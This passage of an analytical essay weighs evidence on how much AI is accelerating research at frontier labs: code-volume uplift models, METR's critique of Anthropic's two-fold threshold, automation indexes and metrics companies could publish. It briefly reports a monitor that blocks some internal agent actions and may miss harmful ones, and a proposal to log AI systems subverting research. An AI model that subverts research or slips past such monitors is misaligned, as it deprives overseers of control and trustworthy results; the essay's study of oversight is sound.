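With f = 0.5 and q = 8, one can solve the first equation for s and put the answer into the second. When σ is exactly 1, the second formula becomes u = s^f. The results are:

| Substitution between code and other work (σ) | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1,040 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 |

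The uplift is above 2 in every row and hardly changes across the last three, so Kwa's conclusion does not depend much on how well code can replace other work. The first row is implausible for another reason, since it would require coding to be a thousand times as fast.

The inference is much more sensitive to its other assumptions. This table keeps σ at 1 and varies how much the amount of useful code has grown and how much time coding used to take:

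| Growth in useful code | Coding was 50% of the work | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 2.83 | 1.87 | 1.52 |
| 4-fold | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.15 |

The uplift falls to 2 or less if half of the code is now padding or of little value, or if coding took up less than a third of a researcher's time. The eightfold figure covers contributors to Anthropic's code in general, who may spend more or less time coding than the people who design training methods.

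METR's trial of early-2025 tools gives a reason to expect padding. Developers in the trial produced 47% more lines of code with AI but were slower. They had fixed their task list in advance, so the additional lines were mostly a longer way of doing the same work. Kwa's method would still give an uplift of about 1.21 if coding was half the work. If Anthropic's code today is 47% wordier than before and otherwise as useful, the eightfold rise shrinks to 5.4-fold and the uplift to 2.3, close to Kwa's central guess of 2.5.

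That correction assumes that wordiness has not changed since early 2025, but agents now write most of the code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. When code takes little effort to produce, people are also more likely to build things of little value. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objects for this reason to any measure that ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. Code can also grow faster than finished work. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code grew by 30% after they adopted agents, while finished work grew by at most 12%.

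However, Anthropic says it does not reward staff for writing more lines of code, which removes one obvious incentive to inflate the count. An uplift somewhat above 2 is compatible with METR's estimate that capabilities are rising about twice as fast, but does not confirm it, because the two figures have different baselines and progress in capabilities also depends on compute, data and how hard new improvements are to find.

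### The threshold of two years in one

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of 2 as an early warning threshold. The company has said that by the time AI compresses two years of progress into one, it will strengthen its protection against model theft and its monitoring of AI development. It therefore matters whether the company can tell when it has crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's method for this in its 8 May review of the February 2026 risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff about their use of AI models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating such effects. METR also objected that the argument overlooked substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. METR's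 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the case depended on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its August public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, though it did not think the speedup had reached a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its models had nearly mastered its most concrete tests.

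According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report was less firm. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

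The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Saying that the factor is below 2 is correct for the central estimate, but it implies a margin that the data do not support. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

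METR's later factor of 1.9 does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, partly because the threshold uses progress in 2018–2024 as its baseline. The threshold corresponds to a METR factor below 2 if Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was faster than that earlier average, and above 2 if it was slower. No single capability index covers both periods well, since tests that suited 2018 models are useless for 2025 models.

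It also matters whether acceleration from causes other than AI counts. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI has sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. If only AI's contribution counts, the estimate of 1.67 derived above would be below the threshold, although help from AI before October 2025 would raise the estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, judging from the assessment and the text of the policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Because the interval around the measured value runs from 1.3 to 3, the date of crossing cannot be determined precisely. The threshold would be more useful as a warning if the company acted once the upper part of the interval reached 2.

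### Records of automation

Companies can also measure how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic published such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

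The rise is fast, but a share of work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did its part instantly and without oversight, the whole would be only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still take as long as before. AI also helps with much of that 74%, which could raise the figure, while the need to direct and check Claude would lower it. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index has Claude leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027. However, the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest, and they may also determine how fast the research goes.

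Anthropic reported that around 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform in August. Like headcount, this measures input, and it is a poor guide to output without knowing what the agents accomplished. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system sent around 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. These numbers measure the workload of oversight. Finding out how many harmful actions the monitors missed requires deliberate tests.

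Anthropic also estimated that, in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion that AI directed. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative, and compute an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

OpenAI's best-known figure on internal use is that the share of its research compute going to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and the growth factor is large partly because the starting point was small. A 100-fold rise could be from 0.1% to 10% or from 1% to 100%, which would mean very different things for the company's research. Like Anthropic's count of agents, the figure measures how much AI the company uses, not what the agents produced or how much sooner the next model arrived.

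OpenAI has published a more direct record of progress in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that loss on text the models had not trained on was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. He proposed that each developer adopt limits based partly on loss, and go past a limit only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

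On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. If AI speeds up that stage most, a company's progress could accelerate sharply while its loss curve keeps the same slope.

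### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a broader set of metrics for companies and outside organisations to track. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for computing and other equipment instead of people. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing labour, or only that chips have become a larger expense. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they move from writing code to choosing experiments and checking results, the change shows which steps AI has made faster and which have become bottlenecks. They also propose recording incidents in which AI systems subvert the research they are supposed to help with.

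These metrics describe automation and its side effects. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, outsiders would also need the quantities in the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues. Estimating the return to research requires yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency and research effort, with experiment compute reported separately from compute for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a constant ratio between the two kinds of compute, and their results depend on that assumption. Efficiency figures would be most useful if companies measured them at several fixed sizes of training run, because gains that appear only at scale would otherwise look like gains on fixed compute.

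The remaining quantity is how much each new model adds to research effort. Staff polls measure this badly, and code volume measures it only under the assumptions Kwa had to make. A company could instead give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others, then compare how many useful results the two groups produce. Teams would have to agree beforehand on what counts as useful, and a few weeks might be too short for anything except engineering. METR's fixed-task pilot was a small version of this design but used only one training script.

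Anthropic already has many of the records needed. The data it showed METR included headcount, training compute, efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and spending on agents. Secrecy is a larger obstacle than measurement for these items, though companies make exceptions. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss series would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but published it anyway. A company unwilling to reveal the size of its training runs could still publish growth rates relative to an agreed baseline year and let an outside assessor check the underlying figures.
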